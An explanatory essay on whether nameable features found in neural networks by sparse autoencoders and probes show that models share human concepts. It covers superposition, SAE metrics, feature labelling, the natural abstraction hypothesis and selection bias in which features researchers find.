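# Whether nameable features in neural networks are evidence that models share human concepts

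## Sparse autoencoders, probes and how features get their names

A neural network computes with millions or billions of numbers that are set by training, not by a programmer. A person can learn very little by looking at them one by one. Interpretability researchers therefore look for larger units called features, which are directions or patterns in the network's internal computations that some method picks out. Since about 2023, researchers have extracted large numbers of features from language models, and people can give many of them names, such as "Arabic text" or "Golden Gate Bridge". Some take this as evidence that the models think in human-like concepts. The strength of that evidence depends first on how researchers find features and where the names come from.

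### Activations and neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Pythia-70M, a small open model common in this literature, the list has 512 entries; in large models it has several thousand. An activation is a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space with one dimension per entry.

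The simplest way to read an activation is one entry at a time. In some layers, each entry is the output of a single computing unit, called a neuron. Some neurons stand for one thing, but others respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. No short name fits them, so researchers began looking for nameable units in combinations of neurons.

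### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues worked out in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Under this hypothesis, a network represents more properties of its input than its activations have dimensions, and gives each property its own direction instead of its own neuron. (Elhage and colleagues call these properties features, whether or not any method has found them.) An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent many more properties if it tolerates a little overlap between their directions. This overlap causes interference, meaning that when one property is present, the readings for properties with overlapping directions shift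 too.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Three properties are each assigned a direction in a plane, with the directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first property is present, with strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the reading along each of the others is −½. ReLU, an operation common in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes the two false readings. Two dimensions can therefore represent three properties without error when only one is present. But if all three are present equally, they cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were present.

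A network can represent more properties than it has dimensions when the properties are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. Many properties of text are sparse. Few sentences mention Byzantium, for example. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass five properties through two dimensions. When the properties were common, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

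It is harder to establish whether large models do the same, and polysemantic neurons alone are not enough evidence. If two properties have a neuron each and the whole arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both properties, but the two directions are still at right angles and do not overlap, as Shi and colleagues point out. Bricken and colleagues describe another way that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. In their example, a network has a single on-off neuron and four equally common properties that never occur together, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one property, three tokens remain equally likely whenever it is off, and the average loss (the penalty for poor predictions) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, there are always two equally likely tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours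 the polysemantic neuron.

The hypothesis also doesn't imply that the directions have names. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as a property that humans can understand, but were reluctant because a network might represent something people do not yet understand, such as a chemical structure that helps predict how proteins fold. They instead had in mind a property that would reliably have a dedicated neuron in a sufficiently large network, though they admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

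### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition is roughly right, each activation is a sum of a few directions out of a very large set. Researchers try to recover that set with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network. They run text through the language model, record the activations at one layer, and train the SAE to rebuild them. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons and trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 learned units, called latents.

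The standard form, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write it apart from the choice of letters, has two steps. An encoder turns the activation x into a list h with one value for each latent:

h = ReLU(Ex + b)

A decoder then turns h into a reconstruction x̂ of the original activation:

x̂ = Dh + c

Training sets the matrices E and D and the constants b and c. Each column of D is the direction of one latent. With d₁ for the first column, d₂ for the second and so on up to the number of latents m, the decoder is just a weighted sum:

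x̂ = c + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₘdₘ

There are usually many more latents than dimensions, but ReLU leaves most of the values in h at zero, so only a few terms contribute to any one sum. Training pushes in that direction by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty. The researcher chooses the number λ, which sets how much error to accept in exchange for fewer and smaller values. The directions all have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the values, without making anything sparser.

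Take an activation of three numbers, x = (5, 4, 1), and an SAE with four latents and all its constants at zero. Latent A has the direction (1, 0, 0), and its encoder row subtracts three quarters of the second number from the first: 5 − 3 = 2. Latent B has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and its row multiplies the second number by 1.25, which gives 5. The row for latent C subtracts the second number from the third, and the row for latent D subtracts the first from the third. Those results are −3 and −4, so ReLU sets both to zero. The reconstruction is

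2 × (1, 0, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (5, 4, 0)

and the remainder is (0, 0, 1). The squared error is 1. With λ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × (2 + 5) = 0.7, and the total loss is 1.7. Whoever goes on to interpret this activation by its latents will talk about A and B. The remainder gets no name, although it may have structure of its own.

The sparsity penalty reduces the size of the latents' values as well as the number of active latents, so the active ones come out too weak. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) calls this bias shrinkage. A popular later design, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest values for each activation.

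Bricken and colleagues chose the simple encoder over more powerful algorithms partly because a stronger method might extract information from the activations that the language model's own layers cannot access. They left open whether models are really composed of such features or whether the features are a convenient description after the fact, though finding similar features in different models inclined them towards the first view.

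### L0, dead latents and explained variance

Papers on SAEs usually report how many latents are active at a time, how many are never active, and how much of the activation the reconstruction captures.

L0 is the average number of non-zero latents per token. In the example above, the count is 2. Karvonen and colleagues give 20 to 200 as the usual range for SAEs trained on language models, because earlier work had found the most interpretable latents there. So even in an SAE with a million latents, typically no more than a couple of hundred are non-zero for a given token.

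A dead latent no longer switches on. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so if a latent's encoder gives a negative number for every activation, the latent always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then have no effect, which leaves training with no signal for repairing it. The OpenAI paper *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) counts a latent as dead if it hasn't switched on for 10 million tokens. In its experiments, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. With a better starting point for the encoder and an extra training term that uses dead latents to model the remaining reconstruction error, 7% were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents. An SAE that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were alive.

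Researchers fix the number of latents before training, and live latents can overlap, so these totals don't measure how many things a model represents. Shi and colleagues cite a warning from the release of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the amount by which activations vary in the first place. With x̄ for the mean activation, and averages taken over many tokens,

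explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Explained variance is 1 when reconstruction is perfect and 0 when the SAE does no better than giving the mean every time. If the mean in the worked example is (2, 4, 0), the activation (5, 4, 1) differs from it by (3, 0, 1), which has a squared length of 10. The SAE's squared error is 1, so if these figures were typical of all tokens, explained variance would be 1 − 1/10, or 90%.

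The measure gives most weight to the directions that vary most, which can be very misleading. In the middle layers of many language models, a few very large activations put most of the variance along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction accurately scores well even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the overall variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

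### Probes

A probe is an older and simpler tool. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which measure without affecting what they measure. To build one, a researcher picks a property, say whether a text is in French, and collects examples that people have marked as having it or lacking it. The researcher then records the model's activations on those examples and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes

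p = σ(w·x + b)

Here w is a learned list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p can be read as a probability. With weights (0.5, 0, −1) and b at zero, the activation (5, 4, 1) gets a score of 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, which σ converts to a probability of about 0.82. The weights w are a direction in the space of activations, so a probe also yields a feature.

The main weakness of probing, as Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, is that a probe can succeed on a property that the model doesn't use. The probe and the model are trained separately, so the probe's success shows only that the activations carry information about the property. A linear probe can also miss information that is present. Shi and colleagues calculate that if a network stores two rare properties at opposite ends of one line, a linear readout captures at most half the variation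 in each, while a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly.

Probes and SAEs differ in when the human label enters, and this difference matters most for the question of shared concepts. A probe starts from a human label. Someone marks examples of French, for instance, and the probe either finds a direction for French or finds nothing. An SAE starts with activations alone and returns thousands of unnamed latents, which somebody labels afterwards. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe concepts as an input to probes and an output of SAEs. They use this distinction to explain some disappointing results for SAEs. On 113 tasks of detecting a concept chosen in advance, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers built on SAE latents did not beat classifiers built directly on the activations. Peng and colleagues think the strength of SAEs is finding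 concepts that nobody had thought to specify, though these concepts may already be familiar to people.

The two tools sometimes overlap. In a test called sparse probing, researchers start with a concept and search an SAE for the latents whose activity differs most between texts with the concept and texts without it. They use labels to choose among latents that the SAE learned without labels.

### From latent to label

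To label a latent, researchers run a large body of text through the model being studied and collect the passages on which the latent is most active. A person or a language model then looks for what the passages have in common and writes a short description. Peng and colleagues reproduce an example from Anthropic's research, a latent labelled "Byzantine Empire". Its passages include English sentences about Byzantine art and about clashes between the Blues and the Greens in Constantinople, a French phrase about the empire of the East, and a Spanish one about the Roman emperor of the East. No single word appears in all of the passages, and they are not all in the same language.

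Labeling millions of latents by hand is impractical, so a language model usually writes the labels. In the basic method, researchers show the model passages where a latent has high values alongside passages where it has low values, and ask what sets the first group apart. They can then score the label by how well it predicts the latent's activity on other text.

Published examples tend to be the striking ones, but *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) also lists the first five latents from one of its SAEs, whose order is arbitrary. GPT-4 labelled them as parts of personal names, especially surnames; actions performed by a subject or object; the letter W and words that begin with it; the number 5; and legal terms and court cases. The labels' scores, which are correlations between predicted and actual activity, ranged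 from −0.11 for the actions to 0.57 for the number 5. Even the number 5 label included weaker activity on personal names and some nouns, the kind of mixture that had turned researchers away from single neurons.

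## The argument from nameable features to shared concepts

A label such as "Byzantine Empire" describes the text on which one latent is active. It takes several more steps to get from a collection of such labels to the claim that a model thinks in human concepts. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

1. The features that researchers have found are a fair sample of what the model represents.
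2. People can name most of these features.
3. The model learned the named features. They are not products of the method or of the text that researchers ran through the model.
4. Each name fits. The feature covers the same cases as the human concept with that name, and plays the same role.

If all four are true, most of the model's concepts are ours.

A made-up example shows how much the conclusion depends on each premise. Suppose an SAE recovers 70% of what a model represents. People can name 80% of the recovered features, the model really learned 90% of the named ones, and the names fit 80% of those. Then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 58%, of the recovered features are shared concepts. If the recovered features are a fair sample, the figure for the whole model is also about 58%, and it is correct to say that most of its features are shared. If they are not a fair sample, the figure could be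 from about 40%, when none of the missing features are shared, to about 70%, when all of them are.

### What it takes to represent a concept

The fourth premise needs a definition of a human concept and a test for whether a model has one. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, offers both. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. He focuses on what concepts do, which avoids the old dispute over what they are. A concept lets people sort cases, so someone with the concept of a metro can tell fairly reliably which transport systems are metros. It also lets people perform tasks, so a child who has learned addition can solve sums she has never seen. People can learn a concept more or less well, and the same child may not yet be able to add negative numbers.

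On this account, part of a model represents a concept if it meets two conditions. The first is coactivation, meaning that the part is active when the input is an instance of the concept. The second is functional role, meaning that removing or manipulating the part removes or changes the concept's effect on the model's predictions. For example, a part that represents addition would be active whenever the network adds, and removing it would make the network fail at sums it used to get right. A "part" can be a combination of smaller pieces, so a direction or an SAE latent qualifies.

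An auto-interpretability score is evidence only about coactivation. To test functional role, researchers have to intervene in the model. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses two similar conditions and adds a third from Jacqueline Harding's work, that a representation must be able to misrepresent. For example, if researchers copy the activity that stands for "French" into a model that is reading English, the model should become more likely to treat the text as French.

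Freiesleben's definition of a human concept is very broad. A hundred years ago "smartphone" was not a human concept, and now it is. By the same rule, a pattern that nobody had thought of becomes a human concept as soon as one researcher finds it in a network and learns to explain it to others. Naming a feature would then make it a human concept, and the argument would show little more than that researchers can learn new things. The conclusion is only interesting if "our concepts" means concepts that people already had.

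### Circuits in image models

The most detailed early case for nameable features came from image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims about neural networks, which they called speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of networks and that people can understand them. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, small subnetworks that carry out recognisable algorithms. The third, which they called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models. After thousands of hours studying neurons, they believed that the typical neuron, or in some cases the typical direction, was understandable. This is close to the argument's second premise, but it rests on the researchers' experience rather than a count of how many were understandable.

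Their best example is a family of curve detectors in an early layer of the image model InceptionV1. Each detector responds to curves of a particular orientation, with a radius of about 60 pixels. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the name is right. Four of them concern coactivation:

- The photographs that excite a detector most contain curves at the expected angle.
- Artificial curves have the same effect, while straight lines and sharp corners do not excite it strongly.
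- When researchers rotate an image, one detector gradually falls silent and the next one becomes active.
- When they optimise an image from scratch to excite a detector, curves appear in it.

The other three arguments concern how the detector works and what it does. The weights leading into it form a readable procedure for detecting curves. Later neurons for circles and spirals use its output. When the researchers set all the weights by hand, following their own understanding, the resulting detector behaved much like the original. Together, these arguments are far stronger evidence than a label with a good score, but nobody could repeat this work by hand for millions of latents.

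*Zoom In* also describes a less familiar feature, the high-low frequency detector. It responds to fine detail on one side of an image patch and coarse detail on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. These neurons confused Olah and colleagues at first but seemed simple in retrospect. The researchers presented them as a possible case of people learning a useful abstraction from a model. They are good evidence that people can understand features, but much weaker evidence that people and models already share concepts, because the researchers had to learn this concept from the network.

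Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors in four different image models, but they called their evidence for universality anecdotal. They also pointed out that correlated neurons in two networks need not be the same feature, since a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies would often be active together. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) studied universality in language models in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, and *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders are now good enough to test it rigorously. But such tests compare models only with one another, and two models trained on similar text could share a feature for which no person has a concept.

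### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), has proposed a reason to expect agreement between models and people too. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides his hypothesis into three claims:

- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system captures the information that is relevant far away from it.
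- **Human-compatibility:** these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence:** a wide variety of cognitive systems learn and use approximately the same summaries.

One of Wentworth's examples is a box of perfectly elastic bouncing balls. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay fixed, while chaos soon erases all other information about where the balls were and how they were moving. Only those three quantities help predict the box's later behaviour, so very different minds have reason to track them. Wentworth thinks that most of the detail in trees, cars and people likewise makes no predictable difference to anything at a distance.

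If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, the fourth premise is likely even before anyone looks inside a network. But Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as an empirical claim and wrote that the tools for testing it did not yet exist. He planned to compute abstractions directly from simulations of physical systems, then check whether people recognise them and whether trained models learn them. Studies of SAEs on language models leave out the first step. They start with a model trained on human writing, so any match with human concepts may come from the writing and not from the structure of the physical world. This doesn't weaken the four-premise argument, because a concept a model learned from people is still shared. But it limits what such studies can show about the hypothesis, which also covers minds that have never read human writing.

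Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, split the hypothesis into finer subclaims, two of which matter here. One is that the set of natural abstractions is roughly discrete. Their example is a spinning gear with speed v and temperature T. One system might track v and T separately, while another tracks only a mixture, av + bT, where a and b could be any numbers. If systems could track any such mixture, a feature in a model might correlate well with speed without being speed, and no human word would quite fit it.

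The other subclaim is that general-purpose minds can learn all the natural abstractions. Without it, people and models might each use natural abstractions but share few of them. Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who has never seen snow and so lacks the concept, but would learn it from very few examples. The subclaim is about what people could learn, so a model could still have many concepts that people do not yet use.

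They were not convinced that Wentworth's theorems supported the hypothesis, because none of the theorems implied any form of universality or showed that abstractions are discrete. Almost two years after he had announced the project, there had been no major experiments. The evidence from machine learning was mixed. Different image networks often had similar circuits and highly correlated neurons. But an early study of convergence also found features that appeared in only one network, and separate training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently. In a study of small mathematical tasks, networks learned different representations in different orders, even with the same architecture and order of training data.

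Chan and colleagues also objected that the theory covers how much information a system has but not how the system encodes it. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so their output can contain all the information in the input without letting anyone recover it. Two minds could likewise have the same information about trees in forms that nobody could translate. Interpretability evidence is valuable here because it concerns encoding. If a simple probe or a single latent picks out trees, the information is in an accessible form. Chan and colleagues thought that empirical interpretability research was already making progress on universality, and that people should judge the hypothesis mostly by evidence other than the theorems.

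### From features to conclusions about minds

Wentworth had argued from nameable features to shared concepts a year earlier, in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He began by observing that many neural networks have a single neuron, channel or direction that is active for trees. He contrasted these networks with a molecule-level simulation of a forest, which contains trees but has no simple part that represents "tree". Since networks with different architectures and training data end up with simple representations of trees, he concluded that "tree" is a natural abstraction. He extended the reasoning to the concept of a human, and then to human values, which he treated as properties of humans, much as branching patterns are properties of trees. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values.

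The step from trees to values relies heavily on the first premise. Trees are a familiar concept that someone looked for and found. Examples chosen because they are recognisable cannot show whether trees are typical of what networks represent.

SAEs have since supplied many more examples. Some readers took the results that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2024 as nearly conclusive support for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The OpenAI paper's first author replied that people greatly overrate how explainable SAE latents are. An explainer on the hypothesis from AISafety.info (2024), an introductory AI safety site, described the available data from humans, some animals and AI systems as consistent with the hypothesis, but answered "We don't know" to the question of whether it is true.

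The same explainer cites activation steering, in which researchers change a model's activations along a chosen direction to change its behaviour. Its example is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which Anthropic held the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent at a high value, so that the model kept bringing up the bridge. Unlike labelling alone, steering tests what happens when a feature changes. If the label predicts the effect, this is some evidence about the feature's functional role. However, the model may use a latent differently in ordinary text than when it is held at an unusually high value.

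Most papers that introduced SAEs made more limited claims. The label scores from Cunningham and colleagues bear on the second premise and half of the fourth. Bricken and colleagues were undecided on whether models are composed of such features. Anthropic reported that some latents in Claude 3 Sonnet respond to the same thing in several languages and in images, which is evidence that those latents track more than particular words. None of these findings establishes what share of a model's concepts are human.

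### Human and non-human concepts

Freiesleben looked at the broader evidence, mostly from image classifiers, and concluded that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. He first challenged the common argument that networks must have human concepts because they do tasks for which people use concepts. There are many ways to do the same task. A network could distinguish sweaters from shoes by their shapes, or by other cues that people use, such as shoelaces. It could also use fine textures that people ignore, or accidental patterns in the dataset, such as differences in background.

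Transfer learning, in which developers reuse parts of a trained network for a new task, suggests that networks learn more than accidental patterns in their training data. Accidental patterns in one set of images would be of little use on another. However, the patterns that remain useful may not match human concepts.

Freiesleben's evidence for human concepts comes from a method by Been Kim and colleagues called testing with concept activation vectors. Researchers train a linear probe for a concept, then move activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model's predictions change. Using this method, Kim and colleagues found that one classifier used colours to recognise fire engines, and that another associated aprons with women. However, the direction may stand for something else that the examples have in common. If every basketball in the set is orange, and nothing else is,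 the probe may have found "orange" instead. The method also cannot discover non-human concepts, since people have to supply the examples. It can therefore show that a model uses some human concepts, but not how many other concepts the model has.

The evidence for non-human concepts comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. In a famous case, noise too faint for people to notice made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. A model that had all and only human concepts would not make this mistake. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues traced such errors partly to patterns that predict the right answer on ordinary images but people do not use. Freiesleben adds that the models get the relative importance of features wrong. Even if a classifier detects a gibbon-like texture in a panda's fur, it should give more weight to the animal's shape.

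Freiesleben also speculates that, for prediction alone, there are probably many more useful non-human concepts than human ones. This guess may not apply well to language models, because people wrote most of the text these models learn to predict, and knowing what the writers had in mind helps to predict it. He expected generative models to be more promising than classifiers, because generating something takes a richer set of concepts than classifying it. He was much more doubtful that single neurons or channels represent human concepts, since many of those with plausible names do poorly on his two tests. This finding does not directly apply to SAE latents, which are usually combinations of neurons.

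### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the possibility that a model has alien concepts, which matter to its computation but which nobody can translate into human terms. They distinguish these from concepts that people already understand and from those that people may come to understand with effort and good explanations.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts are not a serious obstacle. It applies to intelligences with explanatory knowledge "within some explanatory complexity class". In the strong version, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of these intelligences, and in the weak version they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the definition of the complexity class to future work and leave open how to measure "most".

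The field assumes the principle but has not established it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that they offer no arguments for its truth. They argue that interpretability needs some version of it, because researchers could not get far if they could not understand most of a model's concepts. That is a good reason to find out whether the principle is true, and perhaps to work as if it were, but it does not make the principle more likely to be true.

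Nameable features could provide some evidence that models share human concepts, since sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might have returned latents that nobody could make sense of. The strength of this evidence depends on what SAEs can find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that using an SAE means assuming that features are sparse and correspond to directions. A TopK SAE also assumes that a feature is rarely important when it is weakly active. If a model has concepts that violate these assumptions, an SAE may miss them or split them into misleading pieces, and we can learn little about them from its successes elsewhere.

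Even the strong version would not show that models share our concepts, because a person may be able to understand a concept after months of study without having used it before. People could therefore be able to understand every concept a model has, even if they don't already use most of them.

### Some, most, all, or the ones that matter

People who discuss shared concepts often run together four claims that need different evidence.

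There is little reason to doubt the weakest claim, that some of a model's concepts are shared with humans. One good example is enough to support it, even if the features studied are not a fair sample and most of their labels are wrong. Curve detectors come close to providing that example for a simple visual concept.

The claim that most concepts are shared needs all four premises and a way to count concepts. A majority of an SAE's latents need not be a majority of anything in the model. Researchers could instead weight features by how much of the activations they account for or how much they affect the model's behaviour, but these measures could give different answers. For example, nine features out of ten might be nameable while the tenth accounts for most of the model's performance on difficult problems.

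A single non-human concept in a model would disprove the claim that all its concepts are shared with humans, and adversarial examples are strong evidence against that claim for image classifiers. The natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't require all concepts to be shared, since Chan and colleagues note that people need not use every natural abstraction.

The last claim, that models share the concepts that matter for human values, is largely independent of the others. A model could share 95% of its concepts with people and still differ on "harm" or "consent", or it could share very few but match people on those two. AISafety.info distinguishes human values from their inputs, the things in the world those values are about. It says that a specific ethical system, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, is unlikely to be a natural abstraction, but that some parts of human values and some of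 their inputs plausibly are.

This is also where the sharpest disagreement lies. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) guesses that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects AI systems to have concepts alien to ours, "at least in the places which matter". Someone with that view can still accept that models have features for coffee and the Golden Gate Bridge. The two have debated the concept "easy to understand". In a reply under the same post, Wentworth wrote that his first reaction was to agree that an AI would of course not use this concept internally in a human-like way, and to wonder why that would matter. What is easy to understand depends on who is trying to understand it, so a model could know a great deal about the world and still have a different concept of "easy to understand" from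 ours.

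## Why the features found are not a fair sample

There is good reason to doubt the argument's first premise, that the features researchers have found are a fair sample of what a model represents. Researchers found many of those features by looking for things they could recognise, and they are less likely to search for, study or publish a feature that nobody can make sense of. Nearly all the features in the literature could therefore be nameable even if most features in models are not.

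### Eddington's fishing net

This kind of bias is called a selection effect. The method of observation limits which cases an observer can see. In *The Philosophy of Physical Science*, the physicist Arthur Eddington (1939) imagined an ichthyologist who studies sea life by casting a net and concludes from his catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long. An onlooker objects that there are plenty of smaller creatures that the net can't catch. The ichthyologist answers that anything his net can't catch is outside his science and therefore isn't a fish.

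Suppose you catch a hundred fish from a pond, and all of them are longer than six inches. If your net cannot hold smaller fish, the catch is no evidence of whether the pond has any. But if you had sampled the pond's fish at random, the same catch would be good evidence that few were much smaller. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a version of this example in *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*.

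Bostrom also describes a 1936 poll in which the magazine *Literary Digest* predicted that Alf Landon would easily beat Franklin Roosevelt in the American presidential election. Roosevelt won by a landslide. The magazine had taken most of its addresses from telephone books and car registries, which left out many poorer voters, who strongly favoured Roosevelt. The pollster George Gallup predicted the winner correctly with a sample a thousandth of the size, and also predicted the magazine's forecast to within 1%.

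Eddington thought the ichthyologist was right to dismiss claims about fish that nobody could ever observe, but he added a second, more tactful onlooker who suggests examining the net. One can predict from the mesh size alone that the catch will contain nothing under two inches. Similarly, anyone who knows how a probe works can predict, without examining a model, that probes will return only concepts that people already have.

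The ichthyologist's reply has a counterpart in interpretability, which is to define a feature as a property that humans can understand. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to adopt this definition. Under it, every feature would be understandable, so finding understandable features would tell us nothing about the model.

### Where human recognition filters the evidence

Recognition first matters when researchers decide what to look for, because a probe needs labelled examples and people can only label a property they can already identify. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists properties that researchers have looked for inside models, including gender, grammatical number, location, time, sentiment, truth, refusal and political perspective.

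A search for a human concept in a model is a real test because it can fail. A success can also mean less than it seems to, so researchers run control experiments on probes. But even reliable successes only show that the model has those human concepts. They don't show what share of the model's concepts are human, which is what the premise is about. If researchers look for 100 familiar concepts and find 95 of them, the model could still have five other features or five million.

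Some methods also fix the list of possible answers in advance. Network Dissection, a method for image models, measures how well each unit matches a fixed vocabulary of objects, parts, textures, materials and colours. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), the method behind Freiesleben's evidence for human concepts, requires the user to supply the concept. Persona vectors, a newer method for language models, starts from a plain-language description of a character trait. These methods can find only concepts that people supply. A method limited to a vocabulary of familiar textures and objects would have given the high-low frequency detectors in *Zoom In* the nearest familiar label, or none.

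With an SAE, researchers make the choice later, when they decide which latents to inspect. A large SAE has too many latents for anyone to read through, and people who search it for a topic will mostly find latents they can name. Sparse probing also favours latents people can name, because it uses labelled texts to pick them out. The five latents that Cunningham and colleagues listed in arbitrary order are a useful exception.

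Researchers are also more likely to publish features that they can name, since a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge makes a better illustration than one that nobody can explain. Bostrom quotes a story about a similar gap, which Francis Bacon told in 1620. A man in a temple was shown a picture of worshippers who had made vows to the gods and then escaped a shipwreck, and he asked where he could see those who had made vows and drowned. Researchers do have some reason to publish a feature that a model clearly used and nobody could name, because it would be a remarkable discovery. But they would have to show that it was not noise or a flaw in their method, and researchers often treat a good label as the sign that a feature is real.

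The last filter applies to whole methods. Researchers turned from neurons to SAEs largely because neurons were hard to name, and they settled on the usual range for L0 because it gave the most interpretable latents. Pierucci and colleagues point out that researchers commonly judge even methods that use no labels by whether people can label the results. This standard makes sense for anyone who wants a tool that people can read, but a method that recovered a model's features more faithfully and gave fewer nameable ones might have looked like a failure.

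### How much the filters weaken the evidence

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model has 1,000 features. People can name 900 of them if the "mostly nameable" hypothesis is true, and 300 if the "mostly unnameable" hypothesis is true. A researcher draws one feature at random and can name it. The probability of this is 0.9 on the first hypothesis and 0.3 on the second. The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over the other. Here it is 3, so the result favours "mostly nameable" by 3 to 1.

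Now suppose that the features reach the researcher through a search that passes each nameable feature with probability 0.9 and each other feature with probability 0.05. If the model is mostly nameable, the search returns on average

900 × 0.9 = 810 nameable features and 100 × 0.05 = 5 others,

so 810 out of 815 finds, or about 99%, are nameable. If the model is mostly unnameable, the search returns

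300 × 0.9 = 270 nameable features and 700 × 0.05 = 35 others,

so 270 out of 305 finds, or about 89%, are nameable. The likelihood ratio for a nameable find is now about 1.12. Ten nameable features drawn at random would favour "mostly nameable" by about 59,000 to 1. Ten that came through the search would favour it by only about 3 to 1, roughly the same as a single random draw.

Several filters together can produce these numbers without any of them being very strict. Five filters in a row, each passing 98% of nameable features and 55% of the others, would pass about 90% of the nameable features and 5% of the others.

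All that matters for the likelihood ratio is how much more likely the search is to pass a nameable feature than another one:

| How much more likely the search is to pass a nameable feature | Nameable share of finds if 900 are nameable | Nameable share of finds if 300 are nameable | Likelihood ratio for a nameable find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely (random draw) | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| 2 times | 95% | 46% | 2.05 |
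| 5 times | 98% | 68% | 1.43 |
| 18 times (the example above) | 99% | 89% | 1.12 |
| It passes only nameable features | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Probes belong in the bottom row. Every concept they find is nameable whichever hypothesis is true, so their successes can't favour either one.

By contrast, the filter strengthens the evidence from features that nobody can name. One such feature favours "mostly unnameable" by 7 to 1 if it was drawn at random, but by about 19 to 1 if it was found by the search in the example, because that search was very unlikely to find it. The few unexplained features in the literature therefore each deserve more weight than a randomly drawn one would.

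Nobody has measured how strict the real filters are. If researchers knew, they could correct for the filter, and a few hundred found features would be enough to tell whether 99% or 89% of the features a search finds are nameable. But suppose the search passed unnameable features with probability 0.0025 instead of 0.05. Then 99.4% of the features found would be nameable even in the mostly unnameable model, the same share as in the mostly nameable model with the original filter. Researchers could not tell these two cases apart by finding more features the same way. It would help much more to know how many features they examined and could not name.

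### The space outside human concepts

Pierucci and colleagues make the case against a fair sample in more general terms. They write M for the set of all distinctions that a particular model represents and uses. H is the part of M that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them. The rest is X:

X = M \ H

The members of X are called xeno-representations, from the Greek for "foreign". A concept that people have and the model lacks is outside M, so this scheme doesn't include it.

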